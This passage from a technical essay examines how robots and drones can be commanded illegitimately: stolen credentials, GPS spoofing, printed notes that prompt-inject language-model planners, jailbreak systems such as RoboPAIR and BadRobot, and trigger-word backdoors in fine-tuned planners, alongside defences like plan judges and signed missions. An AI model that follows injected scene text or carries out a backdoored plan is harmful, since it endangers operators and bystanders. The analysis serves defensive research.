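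This arrangement relies on a person at the company to recognise the police. That person can ask questions and use judgement, but the section doesn't say how the company should check that a caller is an official, so a confident impostor might get a car stopped or moved. The arrangement is also slow. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers about 870 metres in 30 seconds, and the officers on Interstate 280 had only moments to close the gap.

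The phone line can also fail when officials need it most. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, before the law took effect, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The California Assembly paper records that dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved and were kept on hold for 53 minutes on one call. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive. The 30-second rule addresses the hold time, but the company still needs enough staff to answer calls when hundreds of cars stop at once.

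Waymo has trained more than 35,000 first responders in person, which helps them deal with its cars but doesn't help the cars recognise them. Patrol cars could broadcast a signed "stop" that a driverless car verifies with a police certificate. This would be better evidence than flashing lights, which anyone can buy. But a road worker with a flag or a passer-by warning of a crash won't have a certificate, and a car that obeyed only signed commands would drive past them.

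The level of proof a car requires should depend on the order. It should slow down or wait for anyone who plausibly seems to be directing traffic, because a false signal usually causes only a short delay. It should require much better evidence before it unlocks its doors, drives into a closed area or hands over the controls. Waiting can also be harmful, since a car can block an ambulance or stop on a railway crossing, and the DMV now requires companies to report both. Before it lets Waymo back on the freeways, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to emergency vehicles and construction zones. That ability would have helped on Interstate 280 even if nobody had a certificate.

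## When the operator's credential is stolen

A thief who has copied an operator's credential can send commands that pass every signature check, despite having no authority over the robot. A valid signature shows that the sender had the right key, but not how the sender got it.

*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker already controls a drone's ground station and sends well-formed, authenticated commands. The steel plant can make its credentials harder to steal, restrict what each one permits, make them expire quickly or require several people to approve an order. Each of these measures also makes it more likely that the engineer can't command the robot when it matters.

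### How thieves get a working credential

Phishing tricks someone into giving a password to an impostor, often through a fake login page. Making the robot more autonomous doesn't remove this risk. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) points out that even a fully autonomous drone has people who plan its flights and manage its ground station, and attackers can phish them.

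A fake login page may even have the right address. On 24 July 2026 an intruder took over the DNS settings of CubePilot, an Australian company that makes drone autopilots. These settings direct visitors to the right server. According to SC Media's *CubePilot hit by DNS hijacking attack, warns of potential credential theft* (2026), the intruder could redirect traffic and obtain certificates for all the company's subdomains. A customer could therefore have typed a password into the intruder's server, probably without seeing a browser warning. CubePilot regained control that day and revoked the certificates. It also told customers not to install firmware downloaded on 24 or 25 July until it had finished its checks. The article does not mention anyone taking command of a drone as a result of the attack.

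Attackers can also redirect traffic from the victim's end. In April 2026 the FBI warned that Russian military intelligence had been collecting credentials through compromised routers since at least 2024.

Malware on the control station can copy credentials directly. In 2011 malware reached computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada that supported American military drones, but two accounts of the incident conflict. Shachtman's *Get Hacked, Don't Tell* (2011) reported that a virus had recorded pilots' keystrokes in the drone "cockpits", and that officials at Creech knew about it for two weeks without telling the Air Force's network defenders, who learned of it from the press. Two days later, Air Force Space Command's *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2011) stated that the defenders had found the malware first and notified the base. It described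 a credential stealer, not a keylogger, on a support network separate from the flight controls. Neither account mentions anyone using a stolen credential to fly an aircraft. The support network was stand-alone, and the defenders found the malware on portable drives that staff used to move files between systems, so isolating a control station from the internet may not keep malware out.

A robot that uses a language model as its planner has additional credentials that an attacker can steal. In the design that Nagaraja and colleagues analysed, the server keeps the access keys for the cloud model in readable memory, where anyone who breaks into the server can copy them.

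Some attackers need even less skill. A thief can pick up a tablet that is still logged in or copy a token, and cloud tokens have given access to whole fleets. An insider already has a login. Someone who threatens the engineer can get the password and, if necessary, the fingerprint. Some owners never change the factory password, so an attacker doesn't need to steal one. Recorded Future describes a remote-access service on Unitree's Go1 four-legged robot that gave outsiders full control when the factory password had not been changed.

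### A stolen password in Minnesota

The hijacked Ecovacs vacuums are the best-documented case of someone using stolen credentials to drive other people's robots. *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (ABC News, Australia, 2024) describes the experience of Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota. On 24 May 2024, Swenson's vacuum began making noises like a broken-up radio signal, and the app showed that a stranger was using its camera and remote control. Swenson reset the password and restarted the vacuum. Almost at once it moved again, and a voice shouted racist abuse in front of Swenson's son. Swenson ended the intrusion by switching the vacuum off.

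Ecovacs later told Swenson that an unauthorised person had acquired the account and its password. The company thought the likely cause was credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords leaked from other websites. It told ABC News that it had found no evidence of a breach of its own systems.

The password reset may have failed to keep the intruder out because Ecovacs left the existing session open, or because the intruder had another way in. It isn't clear from the published account which happened. In either case, robot designers should make a password reset cancel every token issued under the old password, and let the owner confirm this in the app.

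The vacuum's four-digit PIN should have stopped someone who had only the password, but only the app checked it.

### Hardware keys and checks on the person

A tamper-resistant chip makes a key much harder to copy. The robot sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it without releasing the private key. Malware on the engineer's tablet can still request signatures from the chip, but only while it has access to the tablet. If the chip requires a button press for each signature, the malware can get one only when the engineer presses the button, and the engineer may not notice that the signature is for a different order.

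The drawback is that nobody can back up the key. If the chip breaks, the engineer is locked out, so the plant has to register a spare chip and store it safely, but a thief might still find it. A chip in the robot protects the robot's own credentials. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) describes schemes that prevent someone who captures a drone from cloning its credentials. The captor still has one working drone until its owner revokes its credential.

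*Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) recommends that drone operators use a second factor, such as a code from a phone, which means a stolen password alone isn't enough to log in. However, a fake login page can pass on both the password and the code within seconds. Some hardware keys prevent this by tying their response to the website's address, although an intruder who has taken over the real address, as happened at CubePilot, could still relay the response.

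A fingerprint is harder to lend or forget than a code, but people in a steel plant wear gloves, and the engineer can't change a fingerprint if a copy leaks. Using the fingerprint to unlock a key on the tablet is safer than sending the fingerprint to the robot. No biometric check helps if the engineer is acting under threat.

These checks usually happen only at login. Spot's token then works for twelve hours, and a copied token works without the fingerprint. The plant could keep checking that the same person is present, for example by having the tablet's camera recognise the engineer's face once a minute. Even if the check wrongly rejects the engineer only once in 1,000 attempts, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false rejection in an eight-hour shift is 1 − 0.999^480, or about 38%. The tablet should therefore respond to a failed check by asking for a PIN, not by stopping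 the robot. The engineer may also reasonably object to being filmed all day.

Checking the device is less intrusive. *Securing UAV Communications by Fusing Cross-Layer Fingerprints* (2025) considers an attacker who uses a drone's stolen certificate to pass off another drone as the original. The certificate passes the ground station's identity check, so the paper adds a check on characteristics of the hardware and its radio signal. A robot could check its operator's tablet in the same way. This would detect a token copied to another device, but not a thief using the operator's own tablet.

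### Limiting what a thief can order

The plant can also reduce what each credential permits. The engineer's login might let the engineer send the robot along recorded routes during the day shift, but not teach it new routes or add accounts. A thief with that login could send the robot on needless walks and look through its cameras, but couldn't send it into the control room. The drawback is that an engineer with a good reason to do something unusual at night may be unable to reach anyone with wider permissions. After this happens a few times, plants tend to give everybody wide permissions.

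Permissions don't prevent damage from a permitted command that is dangerous at that moment. ArduPilot's documentation specifies when a drone may release its parachute, but Amorim and colleagues cite an experiment in which the software released it while the drone was climbing. PX4 checks many flight settings against individual limits, but not whether a combination of settings is safe. An attacker with a valid credential can therefore damage the drone with commands that the software accepts as normal.

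Amorim and colleagues put a monitor called DATUM between the network and the flight software to check each command against rules about the drone's current state. They also isolated the network software so that an attacker who broke into it couldn't bypass the monitor. In simulations of ArduPilot and PX4, DATUM detected all three kinds of attack they tried. This is a modest test, because they had written rules for those attacks.

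The extra protection increased the average delay per message from 3.4 to 4.1 milliseconds on ArduPilot and from 1.0 to 6.9 on PX4. Nearly all the added delay on PX4 came from the isolation, while DATUM added about a quarter of a millisecond on either autopilot. Together, DATUM and the isolation used about 46 megabytes more memory. This overhead seems acceptable for most drones, though a physical drone might perform differently.

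The rules also restrict skilled pilots. Amorim and colleagues give the example of a pilot who releases the parachute early to slow the drone before a head-on crash. They accept this restriction because the rules also protect against ordinary mistakes, and engineers can adjust the rules. The monitor can't identify a thief who gives only safe orders, such as flying the drone gently to the thief's garden.

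An alert might reveal a stolen credential if the plant flags logins from a new country, missions at odd hours or routes that nobody has used before. A thief who logs in once with the correct password is much harder to detect than a burst of failed logins from one device, which credential stuffing can produce. An alert sensitive enough to catch that single login will also go off whenever the engineer works late. The alert should go to someone other than the account holder, because a thief who controls the account may be able to dismiss it.

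### Eight hours or nine

If the plant's credentials last eight hours, a thief who copies one immediately after issue can use it for the full eight hours, while copying it at a random moment gives the thief four hours on average.

Suppose the engineer takes the robot into a drainage tunnel for nine hours. The tablet can control the robot over the robot's own Wi-Fi, but it can't reach the plant's server to renew the credential. After eight hours the credential expires and the robot stops accepting the engineer's orders, even though the engineer is standing next to it. The robot is then stranded for the last hour unless somebody brings in a new credential.

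A twelve-hour credential would last through the nine-hour job, but a thief could use it for up to twelve hours. Even a nine-hour credential would give a thief up to nine hours, so no single lifetime can both cover the job and keep a thief's access short.

The plant can partly get around this by varying what the credential permits. It could issue a longer-lasting credential only for tunnel jobs and make it valid for only one robot. It could also let the credential lapse in stages. Between the eighth and twelfth hours, the robot would accept only orders to stop or walk back to the entrance, so a thief would gain little from the extra time.

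An expiry time on a credential limits a thief only if renewing the credential requires something the thief doesn't have. A Spot robot's token, for example, can be renewed without the password. The robot also needs an accurate clock to enforce the expiry time, and its accuracy is harder to guarantee after a long time out of contact.

When credentials expire quickly, the server that renews them becomes an attractive target, because an attacker who disables it for long enough locks everyone out. Kyiv Post reports a similar dependency in the war in Ukraine. Ukrainian military intelligence says its hackers disabled servers behind the software that Russian forces used to adapt DJI drones for combat, and that troops lost access to their drones as a result.

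### Revoking a credential while the robot is offline

If the engineer reports a stolen tablet, the plant can revoke its credential and notify every robot in contact. The robot in the tunnel is out of contact and will keep accepting the credential. It can't tell whether the plant has sent no revocation or has sent one that hasn't arrived. A thief with a jammer can prolong this by blocking the message.

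Researchers have studied this problem in detail for connected cars, which will exchange signed messages and need to ignore any car whose credentials the authorities have revoked. One approach is to send every car a list of revoked certificates. *Token-based Vehicular Security System (TVSS)* (2024) calls it unreasonable to expect all vehicles to keep an up-to-date copy. Its system stores the full list on roadside equipment and sends cars short lists for their area. The plant could similarly put the list on the robot's charging dock, so the robot would get updates after every trip but not during one.

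The authorities can also stop issuing new certificates and wait for the old ones to expire. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) calculates that a car carrying a week's worth of certificates could still have valid ones for up to seven days after revocation. Waiting is no use if the car carries three years' worth.

A third method is to order the secure chip in the offending car to delete its keys. *Efficient, Scalable, and Resilient Vehicle-Centric Certificate Revocation List Distribution in VANETs* (2018) objects that an attacker who controls the car's incoming messages can block the order. *Formal Analysis of V2X Revocation Protocols* (2017) suggests putting revocation orders inside regular heartbeat messages to the chip. If the chip also stops signing when the heartbeats stop, the attacker gains nothing by blocking them.

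*Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials* (Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) criticizes current standards for being vague about revocation. It presents a formally verified scheme in which credentials revoke themselves with the help of a trusted component in the vehicle. The paper describes this scheme as the first to guarantee an upper bound on revocation time even against strong attackers on the network.

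That guarantee is valuable, but it doesn't help the engineer in the tunnel. If the robot tolerates eight hours without a heartbeat, a thief who blocks the messages has at most eight hours, and the engineer is still stranded after eight hours. For an offline robot, reliable revocation has the same effect as expiry, so the plant still has to choose how long the robot may work without contact.

Revoking a stolen credential doesn't undo what the thief has already done. A robot may continue a mission it accepted before the revocation, and a thief who had administrator rights may have created a new account. After a theft, the facility should cancel stored missions and check every account and key added since the credential was last known to be safe.

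### Approval by several people

The plant can require several people to approve an order, so that one stolen credential is not enough to issue it. Suppose, for illustration, that a thief steals any given credential with probability 0.02 over some period, that its holder is unavailable with probability 0.1 when the plant needs an approval, and that these events are all independent. Nobody has measured these numbers for robots.

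With two keys required out of three, a thief succeeds by stealing exactly two or all three:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

The plant is locked out if at least two holders are unavailable:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

| Approval needed | Thief can command the robot | Plant is locked out |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Any one of three keys | 0.059 | 0.001 |
| Two of three keys | 0.0012 | 0.028 |
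| All three keys | 0.000008 | 0.271 |

Requiring two of three keys makes both theft and lockout less likely than relying on a single key. Requiring all three makes theft very unlikely, but the plant would be locked out more than a quarter of the time. The plant's current setup is closest to the second row, because the engineer, the control room and the scheduling software can each command the robot with just their own login. This is convenient, but it almost triples the risk of theft compared with a single key.

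The very small probabilities in the table assume that the keys are compromised independently, which is hard to achieve. Suppose all three people approve orders with the same app, and a quarter of each key's 0.02 risk comes from a flaw that would expose all three keys at once. A thief's chance of obtaining enough keys is then about 0.0057 if an order needs two of the three signatures and 0.0050 if it needs all three. Requiring the third signature adds almost no protection, and the chance of theft with all three required is about 600 times the table's figure.

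Sharing a building has a similar effect on lockout. If half of each holder's 0.1 chance of being unavailable comes from events that affect everyone, such as an evacuation, the chance of a two-of-three lockout roughly doubles, to about 0.058. The plant should therefore give the keys to people who work in different places and use different devices, preferably with software from different suppliers. An administrator who can reset all three accounts also undermines the scheme, because a thief who steals that person's credential can get all three keys.

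Approvers also have to read each order before they approve it, and they probably won't if they get forty requests a day. Each approver's own screen should show the full order, in case malware on the tablet where the order was entered displays one order and submits another. The robot should check the signatures itself, because if it relies on a server to count them, anyone who controls that server can command the robot without any keys.

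Getting a second signature takes time, so the requirement suits rare and serious changes such as adding an administrator or replacing a signing key. It should not apply to stopping the robot.

### The code locks on nuclear weapons

The United States faced an extreme version of this problem during the Cold War, when it kept nuclear weapons in allied countries in Europe. Allied or American troops might use one without permission, or an enemy might capture one. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, President Eisenhower had also authorised several commanders in advance to start a nuclear war, in case they had no time to call Washington. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered code locks called permissive action links for the weapons in Europe. A soldier guarding a locked weapon could not use it, because somebody else held the code.

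Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, pieces together public information about the locks on nuclear weapons, since the details are secret. Codes are now six or twelve digits long, and a weapon disables itself permanently after too many wrong attempts, so a captor can't keep guessing. Bellovin infers that the vital secret isn't stored in the lock, so taking one apart wouldn't reveal how to arm the weapon. He also argues that a good lock blocks a path that every use of the device has to take.

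Robots can copy the first of these two ideas by storing only the operator's public key. The second is harder to copy because attackers can usually reach a robot's software by several routes, including its radios, its USB ports and its maker's updates. A thief with enough time can also replace the computer and keep the rest of the robot. Making the plant's robot disable itself permanently would be a poor choice, since any prankster could trigger this by typing wrong codes, but it makes more sense for military drones. Euromaidan Press, citing Forbes, reports that Ukrainian forces have put malware in their drones that makes captured ones useless to Russian troops.

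The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* describes the "always-never" criteria that a nuclear arsenal must satisfy. The weapons must always be ready when a legitimate authority orders their use, and must never work by accident or for anyone else. These demands conflict because safeguards against unauthorised use can also delay or prevent authorised use. The two demands correspond to the columns of the table above, since a thief can command the device if it fails at "never" and its operator is locked out if it fails at "always".

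According to Bellovin, the American military opposed locks on its nuclear weapons partly because it feared they would make the weapons less reliable, and partly because it resented the suggestion that it couldn't be trusted. The generals accepted the locks when they saw that they could place locked weapons nearer the front without the risk that Soviet forces would capture and use them. Some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no such locks in 1974, and half of the locks in service in 1981 were mechanical combination locks.

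The best-known story about these codes comes from the nuclear safety expert Bruce Blair, who said that the Air Force set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros because it feared that crews might not have the codes in a crisis. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman, which doesn't quite answer Blair's claim about how the codes were set. Bellovin, in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004), objects that Blair confuses permissive action links with separate "use control systems". If Blair is right about the zeros, the lesson for robots is the same whichever device he meant. People who fear being locked out more than they fear theft will weaken the security, as an engineer does by taping a password to the tablet.

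Bellovin notes that the Soviet Union turned down an American offer of code-lock technology in 1971 and relied on the military, the KGB and a political officer to watch one another. American missile crews also work in pairs, with launch keys too far apart for one person to turn both. Code locks and human approval guard against different failures, so an operator can use them together.

Neither gives much protection once the right people have released the code. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that the danger of unauthorised launch increases after a first limited strike, because war requires flexibility that tight control doesn't allow. The locks also don't restrain the person entitled to give the order. Blair's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* credits American procedure with keeping the decision out of the military's hands, but warns that it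 does too little to restrain a president who wants to strike first without apparent cause. The plant has the same gap on a much smaller scale, because its robot would accept a reckless order if the right people had signed it.

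## Instructions and false signals that bypass the command link

A robot that obeys only its rightful operator still has to work out where it is and how to carry out each order, partly from information that doesn't pass through the command link. An attacker can make the steel plant's chimney drone miscalculate its position, or tape a misleading notice to a wall where a robot's language-model planner will read it. The robot then does something the engineer didn't want, even though every order it received was genuine.

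### A false position

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the time that radio signals take to arrive from several satellites. A timing error of one microsecond changes the calculated distance to a satellite by about 300 metres. The signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can easily overpower them with imitations. The format of civilian GPS signals is public, and the signals contain no proof of who sent them. A drone that accepts unsigned MAVLink messages has the same weakness, because it doesn't check who sent them.

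Spoofing these signals can move the drone without giving it any orders. Suppose the engineer tells the drone to hover beside a chimney, and false signals make it calculate that it is 10 metres east of its true position. The autopilot corrects the apparent error by flying 10 metres west, and may hit the chimney.

Todd Humphreys and a team from the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated the effect in June 2012 at White Sands in New Mexico. From more than half a kilometre away, they sent false GPS signals to a small, hovering helicopter drone. The drone calculated that it was climbing and descended to compensate, until a safety pilot took manual control. Steering a drone along a chosen path is harder than pushing it off position like this, because the attacker has to track the drone's real movements and anticipate how the autopilot will respond.

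Six months earlier, Iran had displayed a largely intact American RQ-170, a stealthy surveillance drone. An unnamed Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that specialists had jammed its command link and then used false GPS signals to make it land in Iran as if at its home base. American officials blamed a malfunction. Neither government has published flight data that would settle the matter. Military receivers can use encrypted signals that outsiders can't imitate, and military aircraft normally also carry inertial sensors, which track movement without radio. Jamming might have left the drone dependent on civilian signals, but that is speculation. The Texas test shows that spoofing works on a small civilian drone, which only weakly supports the Iranian account.

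By 2025 ships and airliners were regularly receiving false positions near war zones, and authenticated signals were starting to appear. In July 2025 the European Union opened a free authentication service on its Galileo satellites. A satellite sends its navigation data with a short code computed from a secret key, then discloses the key about half a minute later. The receiver stores the code and checks it when the key arrives. A forger can learn the key then too, but receivers no longer accept new codes made with it. The receiver's own clock must be roughly right for this to work, which is a problem for a drone whose clock loses the time when the battery is removed.

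Galileo's service authenticates the content of the messages, but a receiver calculates its position largely from their arrival times. An attacker who rebroadcasts genuine signals with a delay may therefore still shift the calculated position. In August 2025, the United States launched an experimental satellite, NTS-3, to test a GPS scheme that also protects the part of the signal used for timing.

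Comparing sensors helps in the meantime. If the satellite position jumps 50 metres sideways but the accelerometers measured no such movement, the drone should stop relying on the satellites. A slow drift is harder to catch because inertial sensors drift too. The plant's Spot is less exposed because it follows recorded routes mainly by matching its surroundings to a stored map. But its cameras can pick up false instructions if a language model interprets what they record.

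### Text that the planner treats as an order

In the design that Nagaraja and colleagues analysed, one component assembles all of the language model's input from the operator's task, a description of the scene, notes from earlier planning and the safety rules. The model has to infer which words carry authority. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in material that the model was supposed to treat only as information. The server also stores context between planning cycles, so text from a sign could presumably still affect the plan after the robot has moved on.

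The first well-known attacks on robots of this kind came through the user's own channel. RoboPAIR, which researchers at the University of Pennsylvania published in 2024, uses a language model to write requests for harmful actions and reword them until the robot's model complies. The researchers tested it on a simulated self-driving system, a wheeled robot and a Unitree Go2 robot dog, with full, partial and no inside knowledge of the target. It often succeeded with every harmful action in their test sets.

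Nagaraja and colleagues list three ways that BadRobot, from the same year, manipulated robots. Contextual jailbreaks use a fictional role or setting to get the model to drop its restrictions. In safety misalignment, the model outputs a refusal but still issues the action. Conceptual deception describes a harmful action so that the model doesn't detect the harm.

Both projects showed that a planner's refusals are a poor last line of defence. However, their attacker could already talk to the robot as a user, and a login would keep most strangers from doing that. An attacker can use a misleading sign without logging in. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such signs and tested them on drone landing, driving, aerial tracking and a real robotic vehicle.

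Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, measured how often a printed note misleads a vision-language model planning a robot's actions. They photographed a table with three coloured baskets, plastic fruit and vegetables, and a note. They gave each photograph to a model with an order to put a fruit in the blue basket, and recorded which item and basket the model chose. They ran ten trials of each combination of 21 notes (20 misleading and one harmless greeting), three table layouts, three wordings of the order and three models, for a total of 5,670 trials.

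The misleading notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. Neither the greeting nor notes that looked like ordinary labels ever changed the result. Notes that claimed authority, such as fake safety notices, worked on GPT-4o and Gemini between 57% and 80% of the time, depending on how the operator worded the order.

On Gemini, the attack's success rate rose from 21.3% with the shortest order to 41.2% when the operator spelled out the whole sorting rule. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that stating a rule makes it possible for the text of a note to change it. Engineers who write longer instructions to be safe may therefore make the planner easier to mislead.

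Qwen's low average understates the risk from an attacker, who would choose the most effective note. One note that posed as an operator's instruction succeeded 80% of the time on average across the three models. Even if the other two models followed it every time, Qwen must have followed it in at least 40% of trials.

In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's written explanation mentioned the note. The success rate is therefore roughly the chance that the model mentions the note multiplied by the chance that it then complies:

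- GPT-4o: 0.351 × 0.767 ≈ 0.27
- Gemini 2.5 Flash: 0.521 × 0.564 ≈ 0.29
- Qwen3-VL-32B: 0.242 × 0.207 ≈ 0.05

GPT-4o detected the notes less often than Gemini did, but was more likely to follow the ones it detected. A plant could flag any plan whose explanation mentions a sign, but it shouldn't assume that every model's explanation will mention the signs that influenced the plan.

Samarakoon and colleagues tried three defences. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene cut the attacks' success rate to 6.7% on GPT-4o, 0.3% on Gemini and zero on Qwen. Asking the same model in a separate call whether the plan matched the order cut it to 4.1%, 2.9% and zero. Covering all text in the picture before the model received it stopped every attack in 5,400 trials, but the plant could hardly use this method on a robot that has to read gauges and valve labels.

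The tests used still photographs, and no robot acted on the plans. The models are also well behind the best ones now available. The 1,800 attack trials per model cover only 180 different situations, each repeated ten times at a setting that makes the answers nearly identical. The result is good evidence that printed notes can redirect a planner, but the percentages may not hold for another model or task.

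### Signs that the robot ought to follow

A robot that ignored every sign would also miss useful ones, such as "wet floor" and "do not enter". Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested seven models on both helpful and misleading text. In one household scene, a helpful notice might warn that the microwave is out of use, while a misleading one might tell the robot to throw away the credit card it was supposed to put on a shelf. They counted a model as following the text if its plan was closer to the text's instruction than to the user's.

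Their defence splits the work between three agents. The first lists any instructions in the picture, the second decides whether to follow the user or the sign, and the third writes the plan. The table gives the results for five of the models.

| Model | Misleading text followed | Helpful text followed | Misleading, with defence | Helpful, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 65.0% | 0.7% | 99.0% |
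| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 45.3% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

Without the defence, GPT-5 resisted every misleading instruction, which would have earned it a perfect score on a test that used only attacks, but it also ignored nearly all the useful instructions.

Many of the test cases involve editing images, where the helpful text is a copyright warning, so the figures are weaker evidence about robots than they seem. The second agent also has only the picture and the user's request. It can reject an absurd sign, but a forged notice that a pipe is leaking looks the same as a real one. To tell them apart, the robot would need other evidence, such as a gas sensor reading or a call to the control room.

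Chang and colleagues also altered images with faint noise that people would barely notice. When they optimised the noise with full access to a model, it made that model follow the misleading goal in up to 94% of cases. The same noise worked on a different model at most 14% of the time, and hardly ever on GPT-4o. They consider this attack less practical against robots, because an attacker can seldom control every pixel a camera records.

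### Triggers hidden in the planner

An attacker can also plant a harmful instruction in the planner before the robot reaches its owner. In *MuTRAP* (2025), Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues built a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a chosen trigger word appears in the robot's task.

Robot companies often use a general language model on someone else's server and train a small add-on to adapt it to a task such as kitchen work. In MuTRAP, the attacker supplies the training data for that add-on or carries out the training. Some of the examples pair a trigger word with a harmful plan, while the rest are normal. The main model is unchanged, so inspecting it would not reveal the attack.

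Al Nahian and colleagues tested seven models, all small by current standards. The triggers produced the complete harmful plan between 97.3% and 100% of the time. Without a trigger, at least 99.4% of plans were free of the harmful behaviour. For all five models tested in a household simulator, the compromised planners completed slightly more ordinary tasks on average than the clean ones, so a buyer who tried the robot on normal jobs would have no reason to suspect a problem.

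They also gave one planner as many as 20 triggers. When they chose the trigger words by hand, the planner also reacted to unrelated words, up to 71.6% of the time in one test, which would soon have exposed the backdoor. Their method for selecting the words cut that rate to 2.5% or less.

The team then ran the attack on a real robot arm on a mobile base, which made a cutting motion on a model hand instead of a plastic apple. Patel (2026) points out in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* that the team had compromised the robot's AI model on purpose, and that the same letters would do nothing to an ordinary robot. Patel quotes Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, who considers the scenario practical because many robotics companies don't train their own models and might use one trained by a third party.

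The attacker still has to get a text trigger into the task description, perhaps in the title of a routine work order. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) instead used an everyday object in the camera's view as the trigger, which would let someone activate the backdoor without access to the robot's orders.

### Checking a plan for harm

The Binghamton group's defence, PROTEA, uses a separate language model to judge the plan. Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) designed it for harmful plans whose steps look innocent one at a time. For example, a robot might put medicine in a cardboard box, do several other chores and then throw the box away.

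PROTEA first removes objects unrelated to the plan from its description of the surroundings. The judge then examines one action at a time, together with the current state of the relevant objects and a history of earlier actions. If it classifies the action as malicious, the robot stops. Otherwise, a second call to the model updates the record, for instance to show that the medicine is now in the box, and the judge moves on to the next action.

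To test PROTEA, the group inserted harmful behaviour into 750 harmless household plans from a simulator, either in one block or scattered among ordinary steps. They compared it with a simpler method that shows the judge the entire plan at once. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of harmful plans the judge caught.

| Judge model | Whole plan: precision | Whole plan: recall | PROTEA: precision | PROTEA: recall |
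|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.902 | 0.940 | 0.807 | 0.924 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.963 | 0.855 | 0.754 | 0.856 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.929 | 0.955 | 0.689 | 0.946 |

For these models, checking step by step caught about as many harmful plans but raised many more false alarms. The judges flagged actions that were merely wasteful, such as throwing away clean towels, or that looked suspicious out of context, such as walking towards a bin. PROTEA helped three other models that had missed many harmful plans when given everything at once, including Phi-4, which had caught only 51%.

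In a working plant, a larger share of the alarms would be false, because harmful plans would be far rarer among an engineer's daily jobs than they were in this dataset. If nearly every plan is harmless, most alarms will be false even with a good judge, and staff may start to dismiss them. Altaweel and colleagues also used their own dataset rather than plans produced by MuTRAP, the group's own attack, so they haven't shown how well the defence works against it.

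Several of RoboPAIR's creators also built RoboGuard, which uses a language model to turn general safety rules into specific ones for the robot's surroundings. The attacker can't send prompts to this model. A program based on formal logic then removes the parts of a plan that break the specific rules. In the group's tests, RoboGuard cut the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to less than 2.5%. Both defences look for harm, so neither is designed to stop a robot from going safely to the wrong room.

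### A signed mission for a hospital robot

AuthGuard-R, which Chepuri and Srivastava published in September 2026, addresses that gap by assuming that an attacker may have full control of the planner. In their main example, a hospital operator sends a robot to carry a package of medicine from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, the robot's camera picks up a printed notice that Station 101 is closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The planner changes the destination and produces a safe route there.

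Before the robot sets off, AuthGuard-R's software converts the operator's request into a structured mission that specifies the robot, the package, the permitted actions and places, any numerical limits such as speed, and the deadline. If the request is ambiguous ("take it to the office"), the software has to ask which office. The operator then checks the mission and signs it. The signed mission lets the robot use the public corridor, carry that package and use its obstacle sensors, but not record video, enter private offices or deliver anywhere else.

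Every piece of information that reaches the planner also gets one of eight provenance labels: operator, supervisor, trusted sensor, camera, audio, retrieved document, memory or model. The label doesn't show whether the information is true. Each field of the mission has its own list of acceptable sources. A trusted sensor may update the robot's current position, for example, but only the operator or a supervisor may change the destination, and only by signing a new version of the mission.

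When the planner proposes Station 103, another program translates the proposal into a standard format and keeps the labels. The authorisation gate checks the signature, the deadline, the robot's identity and whether the mission is still active, then compares each field of the action with the mission. It rejects the delivery because the operator never signed for Station 103. The robot acts only if a separate gate for physical safety accepts the action too:

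| Proposed action | Authorised? | Physically safe? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the package along the corridor to Station 101 | Yes | Yes | The robot goes |
| Carry it to Station 103 | No | Yes | Refused |
| Record video in an empty corridor | No | Yes | Refused |
| Drive towards Station 101 while a patient blocks the way | Yes | No | Refused |

RoboGuard could serve as the safety gate here. Used alone, it would presumably allow the second and third actions, and AuthGuard-R's authorisation gate alone would allow the fourth.

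Chepuri and Srivastava define the attack with three yes-or-no values. For a plan P, X(P) is 1 if the robot can carry it out, S(P) is 1 if every action passes the safety check, and A(P) is 1 if the mission authorises every action. The plan is a safe-looking hijack when

X(P) × S(P) × (1 − A(P)) = 1

The trip to Station 103 gives 1 × 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. Another score measures how far an action departs from the mission, as the weighted share of protected fields it violates. A plan gets the score of its worst action, because averaging would hide one wrong delivery among twenty correct movements.

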